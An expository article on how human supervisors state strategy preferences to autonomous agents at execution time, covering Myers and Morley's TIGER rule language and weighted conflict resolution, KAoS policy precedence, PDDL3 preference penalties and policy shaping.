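# How human supervisors recommend strategies to autonomous agents at execution time

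## What it means to recommend a strategy to an agent

A strategy preference is a supervisor's recommendation about how an autonomous agent should carry out a task, with the remaining choices left to the agent. The agent may be a program that controls a truck or a language model that edits code, and the supervisor is the person who assigns it tasks. The recommendation takes effect at execution time, while the agent is acting, rather than when engineers build or train it or when someone assigns it a task. Researchers in AI planning worked out the idea for rule-based agents around 2001. Users of language-model agents now do something similar when they tell a coding assistant which method to use.

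Suppose a hurricane has struck Central America and a relief team has trucks and helicopters, each controlled by a software agent. The supervisor assigns a survey of roads and bridges in several sectors, and tells the agents to use helicopters only where trucks will be shut out for more than a week. The helicopter rule is an example from *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001), which describes work at SRI International that used a simulated disaster of this kind as its testbed.

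### Goals, commands, permissions, consultations and preferences

The survey is a goal. It specifies the result, a report on which roads and bridges are usable, but not how to produce it. If the supervisor had said "send the second helicopter to sector nine now", that would have been a command, which specifies the action. The helicopter rule falls between a goal and a command. It narrows the choice of vehicle, but the agent still decides which sector to survey first, what route to take, and whether a helicopter is worth sending, even to a sector that will be cut off for a month.

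A supervisor can also keep control of some decisions. Under a permission requirement, the agent chooses an action and then waits for approval before acting. In Myers and Morley's example, the agent needs permission to abandon a survey task with a priority above 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the supervisor refuses, the agent tries its next-best option, continuing until it finds one it is allowed to carry out or runs out of options. A supervisor who asks to be consulted has more control, because the agent lets the supervisor make the choice, such as where to put a staging base, and then proceeds from there.

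Permission and consultation requirements are part of adjustable autonomy, which means varying which decisions an agent may make without asking a person. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* describes this as transferring control over decisions between agents and users, and introduces "transfer-of-control strategies", which set out in advance when such transfers should happen. These strategies concern who decides, whereas a strategy preference leaves the decision with the agent and influences what it chooses.

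An agent under a permission requirement stops and waits every time the condition comes up, so the supervisor has to be reachable and attend to each case. (One of Myers and Morley's consultation requirements applies only while the agent is in radio contact.) The supervisor states the helicopter rule once, in a single sentence, and the agent can keep following it when the radio fails, but nobody checks how the agent applies it.

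According to *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* (Myers and Morley, 2002), conflicts are a significant problem for strategy preferences but cannot arise among rules for adjustable autonomy. This is because an agent under two rules that both require it to ask its supervisor can satisfy both by asking, whereas an agent with two helicopters cannot send one to the west coast and also hold two in reserve. The term "guidance conflict" covers both incompatible recommendations like these and recommendations that the current situation blocks.

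The line between a goal and a preference is less firm. "Survey the west coast by helicopter" could be read as a goal that includes its method. A workable test is to remove the doubtful words and see whether the agent still has the same task. Without "by helicopter", it does, and it can choose its own way to do it, so the helicopter is a preference. The survey is the goal, because without it the agent has nothing to do.

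### An agent that could manage alone

That test depends on Myers and Morley's explicit assumption that the agent can operate fully autonomously, with procedures for everything its tasks require. A strategy preference then only ranks options the agent already has. Myers and Morley saw the appeal of letting supervisors define new behaviours while agents run, but warned that this would need careful control because it could create incorrect or dangerous capabilities. Under their scheme, a bad recommendation can push the agent towards a poor plan, or away from all the good ones, but it cannot add a plan that the programmers never wrote.

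However, Myers and Morley also expect guidance to improve performance in many applications, because they think few agents have plans that match a supervisor's experience, breadth of knowledge and powers of reasoning. So a preference does carry knowledge about which workable method is better, though the agent could have finished the task without it, perhaps badly.

A supervisor may state a preference because of experience. In another of Myers and Morley's examples, the advice is to try contacting nongovernmental organisations before sending vehicles to towns on the west coast. A coordinator might give this advice after learning from several hurricanes that local charities often know a town's needs before any truck can get there. A supervisor may also have information that the agent lacks, for instance that the logistics team is about to borrow half the trucks. Other preferences are matters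 of taste, which a planner has no basis for correcting. In the travel-planning examples of Myers (2000), in *Domain Metatheories*, a traveller asks for three-star hotels with ensuite rooms in Scotland. Myers adds that people often want a part in planning so that they understand the plan and how it came about, a motive that has little to do with the plan's quality.

The reason behind a supervisor's preference matters once the agent has grounds to disagree. If she recommends helicopters for the west coast because she believes the coast road is closed, an agent that finds the road open has good reason to send a truck. But if she simply wants helicopters there, finding the road open doesn't give the agent a reason to switch. She may use the same words in both cases, which is a large part of why it is hard to say how much weight an agent should give her recommendation.

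### Two kinds of agent

Myers and Morley wrote for belief-desire-intention agents. Such an agent keeps a record of its beliefs about the world, its desires (the goals it has to achieve) and its intentions (the actions it has adopted to achieve them). It also has a plan library, which programmers supply in advance. Each plan in the library has a cue, the new goal or change in belief that triggers it; preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it; and a body of actions and subgoals. The agent runs a continuous sense-decide-act loop:

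1. It collects new goals and changes in its beliefs.
2. It finds the applicable plans, those whose cue matches and whose preconditions hold.
3. It selects some of them and turns them into intentions.
4. It performs a limited number of steps of each intention, then starts again.

As it runs, the agent decides whether to respond to a goal or event, which of several applicable plans to use, and how to fill in a plan's variables, such as the vehicle or the destination. Strategy preferences can affect any of these decisions. They can have the most influence when the library contains several plans with the same cue and preconditions. For example, an agent might have one route-finding plan that is optimal but slow and another that is fast but relies on rules of thumb. Both are applicable, and a supervisor's recommendation can decide between them once someone has written it as a formal rule.

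In the hurricane case, a survey goal might make both a truck plan and a helicopter plan applicable. If the agent believes the road will stay closed for three days, the rule counts against the helicopter. If it believes the closure will last ten days, the rule doesn't count against either vehicle. Myers and Morley's prototype, TIGER, dealt with the narrower question of what an agent in charge of one vehicle should do when a second task arrives while it is busy. For example, a supervisor could recommend that the agent respond to medical emergencies involving more than ten people when their severity exceeds the priority of the current task.

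A language-model agent has no such library. It consists of a language model and a harness, the software that builds the model's context, runs its tools and delivers the user's messages. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that takes user input and uses the model to generate either tool calls or replies. A tool call is a request to do something outside the model, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model generates another tool call or a reply. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and the text the model has to process grows with the conversation, up to a fixed limit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves "agent" for systems in which the model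 directs its own process and tool use, and uses "workflow" for systems in which developers set the path in code beforehand.

In a belief-desire-intention agent, a preference is a separate rule that the program matches against the candidate plans on each cycle, so an engineer can trace whether it applied. In a language-model agent, it is part of the text in the model's context. Anthropic lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history as other parts of the context, and an agent running in a loop keeps adding more. The basic loop doesn't require the model to list its options and compare each with the supervisor's preference. Unless developers build a separate check into the harness, the preference can affect what the agent does only through the model's choice of the next tool call.

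A process instruction specifies the method a language-model agent should use, rather than the result it should produce. Users can write process instructions in project instruction files, which a coding agent reads as standing instructions, or send them as messages while an agent is working.

The assumption of full autonomy also has to be checked differently for a language model. A programmer can inspect a plan library to see whether it covers a task, but has to let a language model attempt the task without the recommendation to find out whether it can do it. A recommendation such as "run the tests with the script in the tools folder" might express a preference between methods the agent would have found anyway, or it might be the agent's only clue that the script exists.

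### Two meanings of "policy"

*Human Directability of Agents* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes a supervisor who defines "policies" to influence what agents do at execution time. These policies are standing rules of the form "when these conditions hold, prefer this". In reinforcement learning, "policy" instead means a mapping from situations to actions that a system learns from reward.

A supervisor's policy covers only some situations (the helicopter rule doesn't apply to a medical evacuation), while a learned policy gives an action for any situation the agent can register. If we treat the context as the situation and the next tool call as the action, a language-model agent is itself a learned policy, and the supervisor's "policy" is part of its input. A less confusing name for the supervisor's rule is "standing preference", meaning a strategy preference that the supervisor states in advance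 and that applies whenever its conditions hold.

### From planning to execution

The idea began in planning, before any agent acts. AI planners in the 1990s typically took a description of a domain and a set of goals and returned a finished plan, with little room for the user to influence it. In *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners*, Myers (1996) added an advice-taking interface to a planner that breaks tasks into progressively smaller subtasks. The companion paper, *Advisable Planning Systems* (Myers, 1996), describes advice about both the solution and the process of reaching it. In Myers's later travel examples, some advice concerns the things to use, such as no layovers longer than 90 minutes on domestic flights, and some concerns the method, such as no flying between cities less than 200 miles apart.

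The 1996 algorithm treated advice as hard constraints, conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. If the planner could not satisfy all of a user's advice, it produced no plan. *Planning with Conflicting Advice* (Myers, 2000) offered "soft enforcement" as one remedy, in which the planner favours choices that fit the advice but may disregard advice that causes conflicts.

In 2001 Myers and Morley applied the idea to execution. A traveller who dislikes an itinerary can reject it and revise her advice before anyone buys a ticket, but the relief agent has no finished plan to review. It picks plans as events arrive, in an environment that Myers and Morley call dynamic and unpredictable. By the time a recommendation applies, the helicopter it calls for may be out on another job.

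Myers and Morley wrote that TIGER already demonstrated the value of the approach, but they reported no measurements and did not compare agents with and without guidance. They also treated human-computer interaction as outside their scope. They expected guidance to improve performance in many cases, which is plausible, but a working prototype is not enough to establish that.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

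The effect of a strategy preference is hard to measure because, by definition, the agent could have done the task without it and might have chosen the recommended method anyway. If the agent sends a truck, that does not prove it followed the helicopter rule. In Myers and Morley's formal account, an agent also satisfies a rule whenever the rule's conditions do not arise, so a high compliance rate can be weak evidence that the rule had any effect. Measuring the effect requires knowing what the agent would have done without the preference.

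A formal model can settle that question for the agent it describes. For instance, its definitions alone can establish that two contradictory rules leave an agent with no plan to execute. The model cannot show whether real supervisors write such rules or gain anything by writing them. Laboratory experiments put people in the supervisor's place and, if they include a comparison condition, can show that the strategies people state change the results. However, the tasks tend to be short and artificial, so the size of an effect may not carry over to a relief operation.

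Field exercises reintroduce lost radio links and vehicle breakdowns. They can show that people and agents can follow a common strategy under these conditions. But they have few runs and often no comparison condition, so they are much weaker evidence that the strategy affected the outcome.

Researchers can learn what supervisors recommend to language-model agents, and where the harness puts those recommendations, by studying deployed systems' documentation, their code, and the instructions people write for them. To find out whether the model acts on an instruction, researchers use controlled tests, running the same tasks with and without it and comparing what the agent does. These tests come closest to isolating the effect of a preference, but their results apply to particular models in particular harnesses, both of which developers may replace within months.

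## Formal models of preferences as rules over an agent's plans

Before a program can follow "use helicopters for surveys on the west coast", someone has to translate it into a condition the program can check against its plans. Myers and Morley designed a formal language for this. It is part of TRAC (Taskable Reactive Agent Communities), a framework that adds guidance to agents written for PRS, an existing agent system. They applied it in TIGER (TRAC Intelligence Gathering and Emergency Response), the simulated relief team.

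Each vehicle's agent in TIGER works on one task at a time. A coordinator agent sits between these agents and the supervisor. As Myers and Morley described the system in 2001, the coordinator keeps a pool of waiting tasks and matches them to free vehicles by location, priority, deadline and information about the roads. It passes emergencies directly to a vehicle's agent, which may already be working on another task.

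### The rule language

A plan in an agent's library is code, with variable names like "location.1", and a relief coordinator has no reason to know what is in it. Myers and Morley therefore add a layer of description called a domain metatheory, which consists mainly of features and roles. A feature is an attribute that distinguishes a plan from others that could serve the same task. For example, the slow route-finding plan might have the feature Optimal and the fast one Heuristic. A role is the capacity in which a plan uses an object, and it refers to one of the plan's variables, so Start might refer to "location.1" and Destination to "location.2". Goals also have features and roles. If the goal of reporting progress has the feature Communication and the role Recipient, a rule can use them to pick out all goals that involve communicating with the commander.

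These labels let a rule describe a class of plans without naming any of them. The description is called an activity specification, ⟨F⁺, F⁻, R, φ⟩, and has four parts:

- F⁺, the features a plan must have
- F⁻, the features it must not have
- R, a list of roles
- φ, a formula that constrains what may fill those roles

For example, a specification might have F⁺ = {Survey}, F⁻ = {Heuristic}, R = [Start, Destination], and a formula φ that requires both places to be in the same sector. It covers surveys that avoid rule-of-thumb methods and stay within one sector. A desire specification has the same four parts but describes goals instead of plans.

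A rule also needs conditions that determine when it applies, which Myers and Morley call the agent context. The agent context is a triple ⟨Φ, Δ, A⟩. Φ contains formulas about the agent's beliefs, Δ contains desire specifications for goals it has adopted, and A contains activity specifications for plans it is already carrying out. The preconditions of a plan, in contrast, usually concern only the agent's beliefs about the world.

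Because goals break down into subgoals, and an agent may pursue several goals at once, the context must also specify which goals it refers to. The current goal is the one for which the agent is choosing a plan. Local goals are the current goal and its ancestors, and global goals are all the goals the agent has. If a supervisor wants vehicles to take main roads during evacuations, the rule should refer to local goals, because when the agent chooses a route, finding a route is the current goal and the evacuation is one of its ancestors. If the rule referred to global goals, it would also apply when the agent chose a route for an unrelated survey while an evacuation was pending.

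A strategy preference is a pair ⟨κ, α⟩, where κ is an agent context and α is an activity specification. When the agent's state matches κ, the rule recommends plans, and particular values for their variables, that match α. Myers and Morley's example is "Adopt medical emergency tasks that involve more than 5 people". Its context covers goals of responding to a new medical task that affects more than five people. Its activity specification contains only the required feature Adopt.

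If programmers later write another plan for taking on tasks and tag it Adopt, this rule will cover it too. But supervisors can only ask for distinctions that programmers have labelled. If nobody has tagged the plans by fuel use, a supervisor can't use a feature to recommend the economical ones. A rule also applies to a single agent, so it can't guarantee that two helicopters stay in reserve. Myers and Morley thought such a preference would need a way to coordinate choices across a group of agents.

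### Rules as a filter

Myers and Morley's original semantics treats the rules as a filter. On each cycle, the agent finds the applicable plans for its goal and the rules whose context matches its current state. It then discards every plan that doesn't match those rules' activity specifications and chooses from the rest.

Myers and Morley liked the simplicity of this scheme but found that it fails when rules contradict each other. If one rule recommends plan P and another forbids it, the first removes every plan except P and the second removes P. The agent then has no plan left to execute, even though it has procedures for achieving its goal.

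A single reasonable rule can also cause trouble if it applies at the wrong moment. Myers and Morley imagine that a medical emergency affecting more than five people comes in when every vehicle is busy. They say both plans for adopting the task need a free vehicle, so the only applicable plan is to ignore the emergency. The rule removes that plan because the plan lacks the feature Adopt. This leaves the agent with no plan, although the supervisor who wrote the rule clearly expected a vehicle to respond.

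However, this is not what happens with the plans as they define them in the same paper:

| Plan | Applicable when | Effect | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate-Response | the vehicle is free | starts the new task | Adopt |
| Delay-Response | the vehicle is busy | records the new task as pending | Adopt, Delay |
| Ignore-Response | always | leaves the new task to other agents | Ignore |

Delay-Response applies exactly when the vehicle is busy, and it has the feature Adopt, so the filter would keep it and the agent would queue the emergency behind its current task. The supervisor might not like that, but it satisfies her rule as written. To produce the failure that the text describes, the rule must also prohibit Delay.

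### Kinds of conflict

Myers and Morley define a plan selection conflict as one in which rules make incompatible recommendations for the same goal in the same cycle. The conflict is direct if the recommendations themselves contradict each other. The contradiction may be explicit, as with "execute P" and "don't execute P", or it may depend on another restriction. For example, "execute P" and "execute Q" conflict if a control policy allows the agent only one response to each goal. Two rules can also require different values for the same variable, such as two destinations.

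An indirect conflict arises when the recommendations are compatible but the plans later interfere with each other, for example because both need the same resource. A program can detect direct conflicts by comparing recommendations. Detecting indirect conflicts would require predicting how plans will interact, which Myers and Morley considered an open research problem and did not address.

The busy vehicle is an example of a situated guidance conflict. The rule would recommend a plan that fits the goal, but one of the plan's preconditions fails because of something the agent believes or is already doing. The agent can act to make some preconditions true, but not others, such as good weather for a flight.

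### Ranking plans instead of removing them

Myers and Morley's 2002 method gives each rule a weight that reflects how strong the preference is. The agent ranks each candidate plan p by the formula

rank(p) = total weight of the rules p satisfies − total weight of the rules p violates

and chooses the plan with the highest rank. If "execute P" has weight 4 and "don't execute P" has weight 1, P scores 4 − 1 = 3 and every other plan scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the agent executes P. If the weights are equal, every plan scores 0, and the agent chooses as if the supervisor had stated neither rule.

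Ranking doesn't solve the problem of the busy vehicle, because the plan the supervisor wants, Immediate-Response, isn't applicable and so isn't among the candidates.

### Clearing the way for a blocked plan

To deal with this, Myers and Morley let the agent construct additional candidates, which they call proactive plans. A proactive plan first clears the obstacle and then does what the blocked plan would have done. The agent constructs it as follows:

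1. It finds a plan whose cue matches the goal but which has at least one failed precondition.
2. For each failed precondition, it looks for a resolution plan, meaning a plan that makes the condition true and that the agent can use now. If any failed precondition has no resolution plan, the blocked plan stays blocked.
3. It puts the steps of the resolution plans before the steps of the blocked plan.
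4. It gives the combined plan the features and roles of all its parts.

TIGER has two resolution plans, both of which free the vehicle. The plan with the feature DelayCurrent pauses the current task and marks it as pending, while the plan with the feature DropCurrent terminates the task and marks it as ignored. Combining each with Immediate-Response gives the agent one plan that pauses the current task to deal with the new one, and another that drops the current task instead.

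The combined plans must inherit features so the supervisor can influence how the agent frees the vehicle. Myers and Morley considered simply adding a subgoal, "make the vehicle available", to Immediate-Response. But the agent would then choose between pausing and dropping only after choosing Immediate-Response, too late for a rule to compare the two options. They acknowledge that programmers could easily have written the two combined plans by hand, and expect the method to be worthwhile in larger libraries, where it avoids duplication.

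Proactive plans slightly weaken the guarantee that a preference can't add a plan the programmers never wrote. Every part of a proactive plan comes from the library, but the agent may carry out those parts in a combination that no programmer considered.

Interrupting a task can also be awkward. In Myers and Morley's example, a truck has already picked up supplies for an emergency when the agent terminates the task. The truck should at least take the supplies to a local depot so that another agent can deliver them. An agent can't undo its physical actions by restoring a saved state, as some software does after an interruption. It needs clean-up procedures that take it from its current state to a safe one, and programmers generally write these case by case. Myers and Morley wrote TIGER's by hand, which was feasible because each task had fewer than five subtasks and no task depended on another.

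Under the formal definition, the agent can start a proactive plan immediately because it believes that all of the plan's preconditions hold. But the definition includes no check that they will still hold after the clean-up. A truck with enough fuel to reach the emergency might not have enough after a detour to the depot.

An agent that built and considered every possible proactive plan might also abandon important work for trivial new tasks. TIGER therefore adds a proactive plan to the candidates only under three conditions:

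1. The current task isn't nearly finished. The agent estimates the time remaining and compares it with a threshold.
2. The new task's priority is at least as high as the current task's.
3. At least one strategy preference has a context that matches the present situation and an activity specification that matches the proactive plan.

Myers and Morley intended to replace these fixed conditions with policies that supervisors could write. For example, a policy might allow interruptions only when the new task has higher priority and the cost of recovery is below 0.5. The agent would ask the supervisor about cases that the policies didn't settle. If it asked her about every case, she might have to make decisions constantly.

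The third condition is easier to meet than it seems. Suppose the supervisor's only rule is that agents shouldn't drop their current task. The plan that pauses the task matches this rule, because it doesn't drop anything. So a rule she wrote to protect ongoing work can be enough to make an interruption one of the options.

### A busy vehicle and an emergency

To see how the parts fit together, suppose a truck is halfway through a survey of priority 4 when the coordinator sends its agent a medical emergency of priority 8, affecting twelve people. The supervisor has stated two relevant rules:

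- The emergency rule, with weight 5, requires Adopt and prohibits Delay.
- The no-dropping rule, with weight 3, prohibits DropCurrent.

Under the filter semantics the agent would have no plan. Immediate-Response needs a free vehicle, and the emergency rule removes both Delay-Response and Ignore-Response. In the later version, the agent also considers pausing or dropping the survey. Both proactive plans meet TIGER's conditions, since much of the survey remains, the emergency has higher priority, and both plans match the emergency rule. (DelayCurrent refers to delaying the old task, so it doesn't conflict with the prohibition on Delay, which refers to the new one.)

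Delay-Response and Ignore-Response both violate the emergency rule and satisfy the no-dropping rule, so each scores −5 + 3 = −2. Pausing the survey satisfies both rules and scores 5 + 3 = 8. Dropping it satisfies only the emergency rule and scores 5 − 3 = 2. The agent therefore pauses the survey and goes to the emergency, as the supervisor presumably wanted.

Now suppose that a relief convoy is waiting for the results of the survey, and the supervisor adds a no-interruption rule with weight 6, which prohibits both DelayCurrent and DropCurrent. This adds 6 to the scores for delaying and ignoring the emergency, and subtracts 6 from the scores for pausing and dropping the survey. The middle column below shows the results:

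| Response | Two original rules | No-interruption rule added | Emergency rule also split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the emergency | −2 | 4 | 10 |
| Ignore the emergency | −2 | 4 | 8 |
| Pause the survey | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Drop the survey | 2 | −4 | −4 |

The no-interruption rule outweighs the emergency rule, so the truck continues its survey. That may be what the supervisor intended when she gave the new rule a higher weight. But responding late and ignoring the emergency are tied at 4, so under this ranking the agent has no reason to prefer reaching twelve injured people late over not reaching them at all.

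The tie arises because a plan either matches an activity specification as a whole or violates it. Delay-Response meets half of the emergency rule by adopting the task, but it gets no credit for this. The supervisor could break the tie by splitting the rule in two, with a weight of 3 for requiring Adopt and 2 for prohibiting Delay. Delaying would then score 10 and ignoring 8, as in the last column, and the agent would attend to the emergency after the survey. She would have to anticipate the tie to know to split the rule.

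### What follows from adding weights

Because the formula adds weights, several weak preferences can override a strong one. Suppose the supervisor replaced the no-interruption rule, which has weight 6, with two rules of weight 3 each. One prohibits interrupting surveys, and the other interrupting work for the operations manager. Neither could override the emergency rule alone, but if the truck is doing a survey for the operations manager, both apply, and the scores are again 4, 4, 2 and −4.

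This may be reasonable if the rules reflect separate concerns, such as the convoy's need for the survey and a promise to the manager. If they express the same concern, the formula counts it twice. This can happen by accident when a supervisor forgets that she has already stated a preference and restates it in different words.

Myers and Morley describe the formula as rewarding satisfaction and punishing violation. These two parts are redundant if a plan either satisfies or violates each rule, because its rank then equals the total weight of all the rules minus twice the weight of those it violates. The total is the same for every plan, so each weight is effectively a penalty for breaking a rule, and the agent picks the plan with the lowest total penalty.

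Any finite penalty can be outweighed, so the supervisor can't express "never" through the ranking alone. The agent also takes the best available plan, whatever its score, even if every option violates nearly everything she asked for. This keeps the agent working, but in some situations she might prefer that it stop and ask. A permission requirement would suit those situations better than a large weight.

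The supervisor also has to choose the weights, and small differences can change what the agent does. In the example, the agent pauses the survey if the no-interruption rule has weight 4, but not if it has weight 6. Myers and Morley assume that each rule comes with a weight and don't explain how a supervisor should choose it. Elsewhere in the paper, they reject using a single formula to decide whether an interruption is worthwhile in every case, partly because it would have to relate values that are "not directly comparable". The same objection seems to apply to the weights, since a supervisor who gives 5 to answering emergencies and 6 to finishing surveys has to compare such values before seeing the emergency. The weight is also the same whether six people are hurt or six hundred, unless she writes separate rules.

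Weights are separate from task priorities, and the difference could confuse a supervisor. TIGER compares priorities before it ranks the plans. If the emergency had priority 3 and the survey priority 4, the agent wouldn't consider interrupting the survey, even if the supervisor raised the weight of the emergency rule from 5 to 100.

### What the prototype can show

TIGER shows that a program can apply rules of this kind while it runs, and that the repaired semantics can give an agent something to do where the filter left it with nothing. It also shows that programmers can write the necessary clean-up procedures for a small set of independent tasks. These are claims about what the software can do, so they don't require a user study.

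But Myers and Morley don't report a study in which relief coordinators, or anyone else, used TIGER. So their work doesn't show whether supervisors could express their preferences as rules, choose weights that reflect what they want, or predict what an agent will do with those rules and weights. Nor does it show how often conflicts would arise in a real operation. They use the helicopter rule to illustrate the language, but they don't report an agent following it.

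In their busy-vehicle example, the designers of the language mistakenly wrote that a rule would leave the agent without a plan, when their own definitions leave it one. This may be only a drafting error, but supervisors could easily make similar mistakes, because the effect of a rule depends on the preconditions of plans that most of them will never read. They would probably discover these mistakes only when a truck did something unexpected.

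Myers and Yorke-Smith (2005) later widened the problem in *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent*, which proposes a belief-desire-intention framework for an assistant that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. They call the user's guidance "advice". Because the tasks may be inconsistent or infeasible, the agent needs a way to decide which goals to adopt and when to revise its commitments, as well as how to carry them out.

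### Fixed precedence in KAoS

Instead of using weights, a system can resolve contradictions by putting rules in a fixed order and following the higher-ranked rule. In the 2001 version of TIGER, each rule marked a class of actions as something the agent should or should not do, and Myers and Morley used an ordering of the rules to settle direct conflicts.

KAoS, a set of policy services from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, takes a similar approach, but its policies are closer to regulations than to recommendations. They permit, forbid or require an action, or waive a requirement. The system doesn't need the agents' consent to enforce these policies, and the agents may not be aware of them (Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues, 2003, *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*). Where possible, software outside the agent blocks a forbidden action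 before it happens.

KAoS detects a conflict when one policy permits an action that another forbids, when one requires an action that another forbids, or when one requires an action and another waives that requirement. According to *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004), precedence depends on the policies' numeric priorities and on which policy was updated more recently. If these don't resolve the conflict, the system prompts an administrator, who can remove one of the policies, change its priority, or have the system "harmonise" the two by rewriting one so that they no longer overlap. Jung and colleagues were also developing a way to split a policy into overlapping and non-overlapping parts, so that the administrator could give each part its own priority.

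Bradshaw and colleagues illustrate harmonisation with a fictional country, Arabello, that joins a military coalition. Arabello's headquarters forbids its agents to communicate with anyone outside, then adds a higher-priority policy that allows one intelligence agent to send the coalition reports about enemy submarines. KAoS leaves the new permission unchanged and replaces the general ban with three narrower ones that together cover every case except the permitted one. Arabello's other agents still can't communicate with outsiders, the intelligence agent can't communicate with outsiders who don't belong to the coalition, and it can't send coalition members anything except the submarine reports.

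Fixed precedence gives a different result in the case of the two weak rules against interruptions. The emergency rule has the highest priority, 5, so it overrides the weak rules however many the supervisor adds, and the truck pauses its survey. She can predict the outcome more easily because she only needs to know which rule ranks higher. But one rule of priority 5 also overrides any number of rules of priority 4, even if each reflects a different and serious concern.

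KAoS normally resolves conflicts before it sends policies out for enforcement. This keeps the enforcement software fast and lets an administrator deal with a contradiction before any agent has to act on it. Bradshaw and colleagues found in limited tests that resolution took a fraction of a second, although the tests measured only speed, not whether administrators made good choices.

But policies can cause problems without contradicting each other. In an example from Jung and colleagues, one policy stops the members of a group from communicating with each other and another stops them from communicating with outsiders, so together the policies prevent the members from communicating at all. Jung and colleagues hoped that a future version would flag such cases. They also recognised that an agent may be unable to carry out a policy because of its earlier obligations or because too many tasks need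 the same resources, as with the busy truck, but they left that to future work too.

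## Formal models of how much weight a recommendation should get

TIGER and KAoS do not specify what a rule's weight or priority measures. Other researchers have defined it as how much a supervisor would give up to have her recommendation followed, or as the probability that her advice is correct. Alternatively, the agent can infer what she is trying to achieve, or learn from experience whether following advice improves results.

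### A price for breaking a preference

PDDL is the standard language for describing problems in the International Planning Competitions. A PDDL problem has a starting state and a goal, and can include a quantity to minimise, such as fuel or time. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) extended the language to PDDL 3.0, which also lets users state conditions on how a plan reaches its goal.

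A plan takes the world through a series of states, from S₀ to Sₙ. The new operators specify when a condition must hold along the way. The main ones are:

| Operator | Satisfied if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds in every state | No truck is ever on the west coast |
| sometime φ | φ holds in at least one state | A helicopter is over the west coast at some point |
| at-most-once φ | φ holds during at most one unbroken stretch | A truck visits the depot no more than once |
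| sometime-after φ ψ | whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later | After a truck enters a flooded sector, headquarters has a report |

A supervisor could misjudge what these definitions allow, even though they are exact. For instance, one report at the end of the day satisfies sometime-after, however many flooded sectors the trucks have entered. If she wants prompt reports, she needs the always-within operator, which adds a time limit.

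The operators also describe states rather than actions, so "Use helicopters for surveys on the west coast" has to become a condition on where vehicles are, such as "no truck is ever on the west coast". A truck that is only delivering water there would also violate this condition. Gerevini and Long saw the value of letting users refer to actions, but left it out of this version.

A user can make any of these conditions a hard constraint or a soft preference, which a plan may violate for a penalty. Hard constraints can make a task unsolvable because, like the filter in Myers and Morley's original semantics, they remove every plan that violates them, even if none remain. Suppose the supervisor makes "no truck is ever on the west coast" a hard constraint, and then the only helicopter breaks down. Every plan that completes the survey now uses a truck, so the planner has no acceptable plan, even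 though the road is open and a truck is available.

Kim, Banks and Shah (2017), in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies*, chose soft preferences over hard constraints because some of the strategies they collected from people might be poor or impossible to follow. Hard constraints can speed up planning, because a planner can use them to rule out parts of its search, which it can't do directly with preferences. They also suit conditions that have no exceptions, such as Gerevini and Long's examples of legal constraints and operating procedures.

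Kim and colleagues write the planner's objective as minimising

total cost = Σ c(a) + Σ λ(p)

where the first sum covers the plan's actions a, each with cost c(a), and the second covers the preferences p that the plan breaks, each with penalty λ(p).

Suppose the helicopter preference has a penalty of 20 and the cheapest plan that follows it costs 100. If the best truck plan costs 85, the penalty brings its total to 105, so the planner sends the helicopter. If the truck plan costs 79, its total is 99, and the planner sends the truck. In effect, the supervisor has accepted up to 20 in extra action costs for a helicopter. This also limits the damage from a bad recommendation, because a planner that finds the best plan will never exceed that amount to satisfy the preference.

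Penalties add up as Myers and Morley's rule weights do, but they are on the same scale as fuel or time. A supervisor can therefore decide how many extra litres of fuel a helicopter survey is worth, which is easier than deciding whether the preference deserves a weight of 5 or 6.

The supervisor still has to be careful about what each penalty covers. In an example from Gerevini and Long, the user wants tourists to visit Paris. If "every tourist visits Paris" is a single preference, the plan incurs one penalty whether one tourist misses Paris or fifty do. If each tourist has a separate preference, the plan incurs a penalty for each one who misses Paris. Similarly, if the supervisor writes one preference that covers all her trucks, once one truck has gone to the west coast, sending the others there adds no further penalty. PDDL 3.0 doesn't measure degrees of violation either, so a truck that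 spends ten minutes on the coast incurs the same penalty as one that spends a week there.

Setting the penalties can be difficult. As Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, point out, a preference that should always take priority over time or fuel needs a penalty larger than any possible saving, and the user may not know how large a saving is possible. They suggest limiting the cost instead of raising the penalty. To give a preference priority over the length of the plan, the planner minimises

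(1 if the plan breaks the preference, otherwise 0) + (1 − 1/total time)

As long as every plan takes at least one unit of time, the second part lies between 0 and 1. Any plan that follows the preference then scores below 1, and any plan that breaks it scores 1 or more. The length of a plan matters only when comparing plans that all follow the preference or all break it. The supervisor gets her helicopter even if the survey takes ten times as long, so she needs to be sure she wants it despite the delay.

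In one of the competition problems, trucks buy goods at markets and take them to a depot. The penalties for missing soft goals, such as storing as much as possible, range from 4 to 12, while most preferences about method have penalties of 1 to 3. Gerevini and Long explain that in this problem the results generally matter more than how the trucks achieve them. But two preferences about the order in which certain goods reach the depot have the highest penalty, 13, because the balance between those goods is especially important.

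The exact penalty may not matter much when the advice is good. When Kim and colleagues varied it from 1% to 50% of a problem's estimated cost, the plans remained stable, probably because nearly all the strategies people had given were helpful. At every setting, the planners also rejected strategies that the researchers had deliberately made infeasible. The penalty matters more when a strategy is feasible but costly, because it then determines whether the planner follows the strategy. Kim and colleagues list setting the weights in advance as a limitation, and would like the system to adjust them according to how useful each strategy is.

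A penalty also doesn't depend on the supervisor's reasons. If she recommended helicopters because she thought the coast road was closed, the penalty stays at 20 even after the agent finds the road open. To reduce it, the agent would need some estimate of whether her advice is correct.

### The probability that the advice is correct

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, make that probability the basis of the weight. Their agent learns a simple video game by trial and error while a teacher labels some of its moves "right" or "wrong". The agent assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action in a given situation minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is a good one is

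C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

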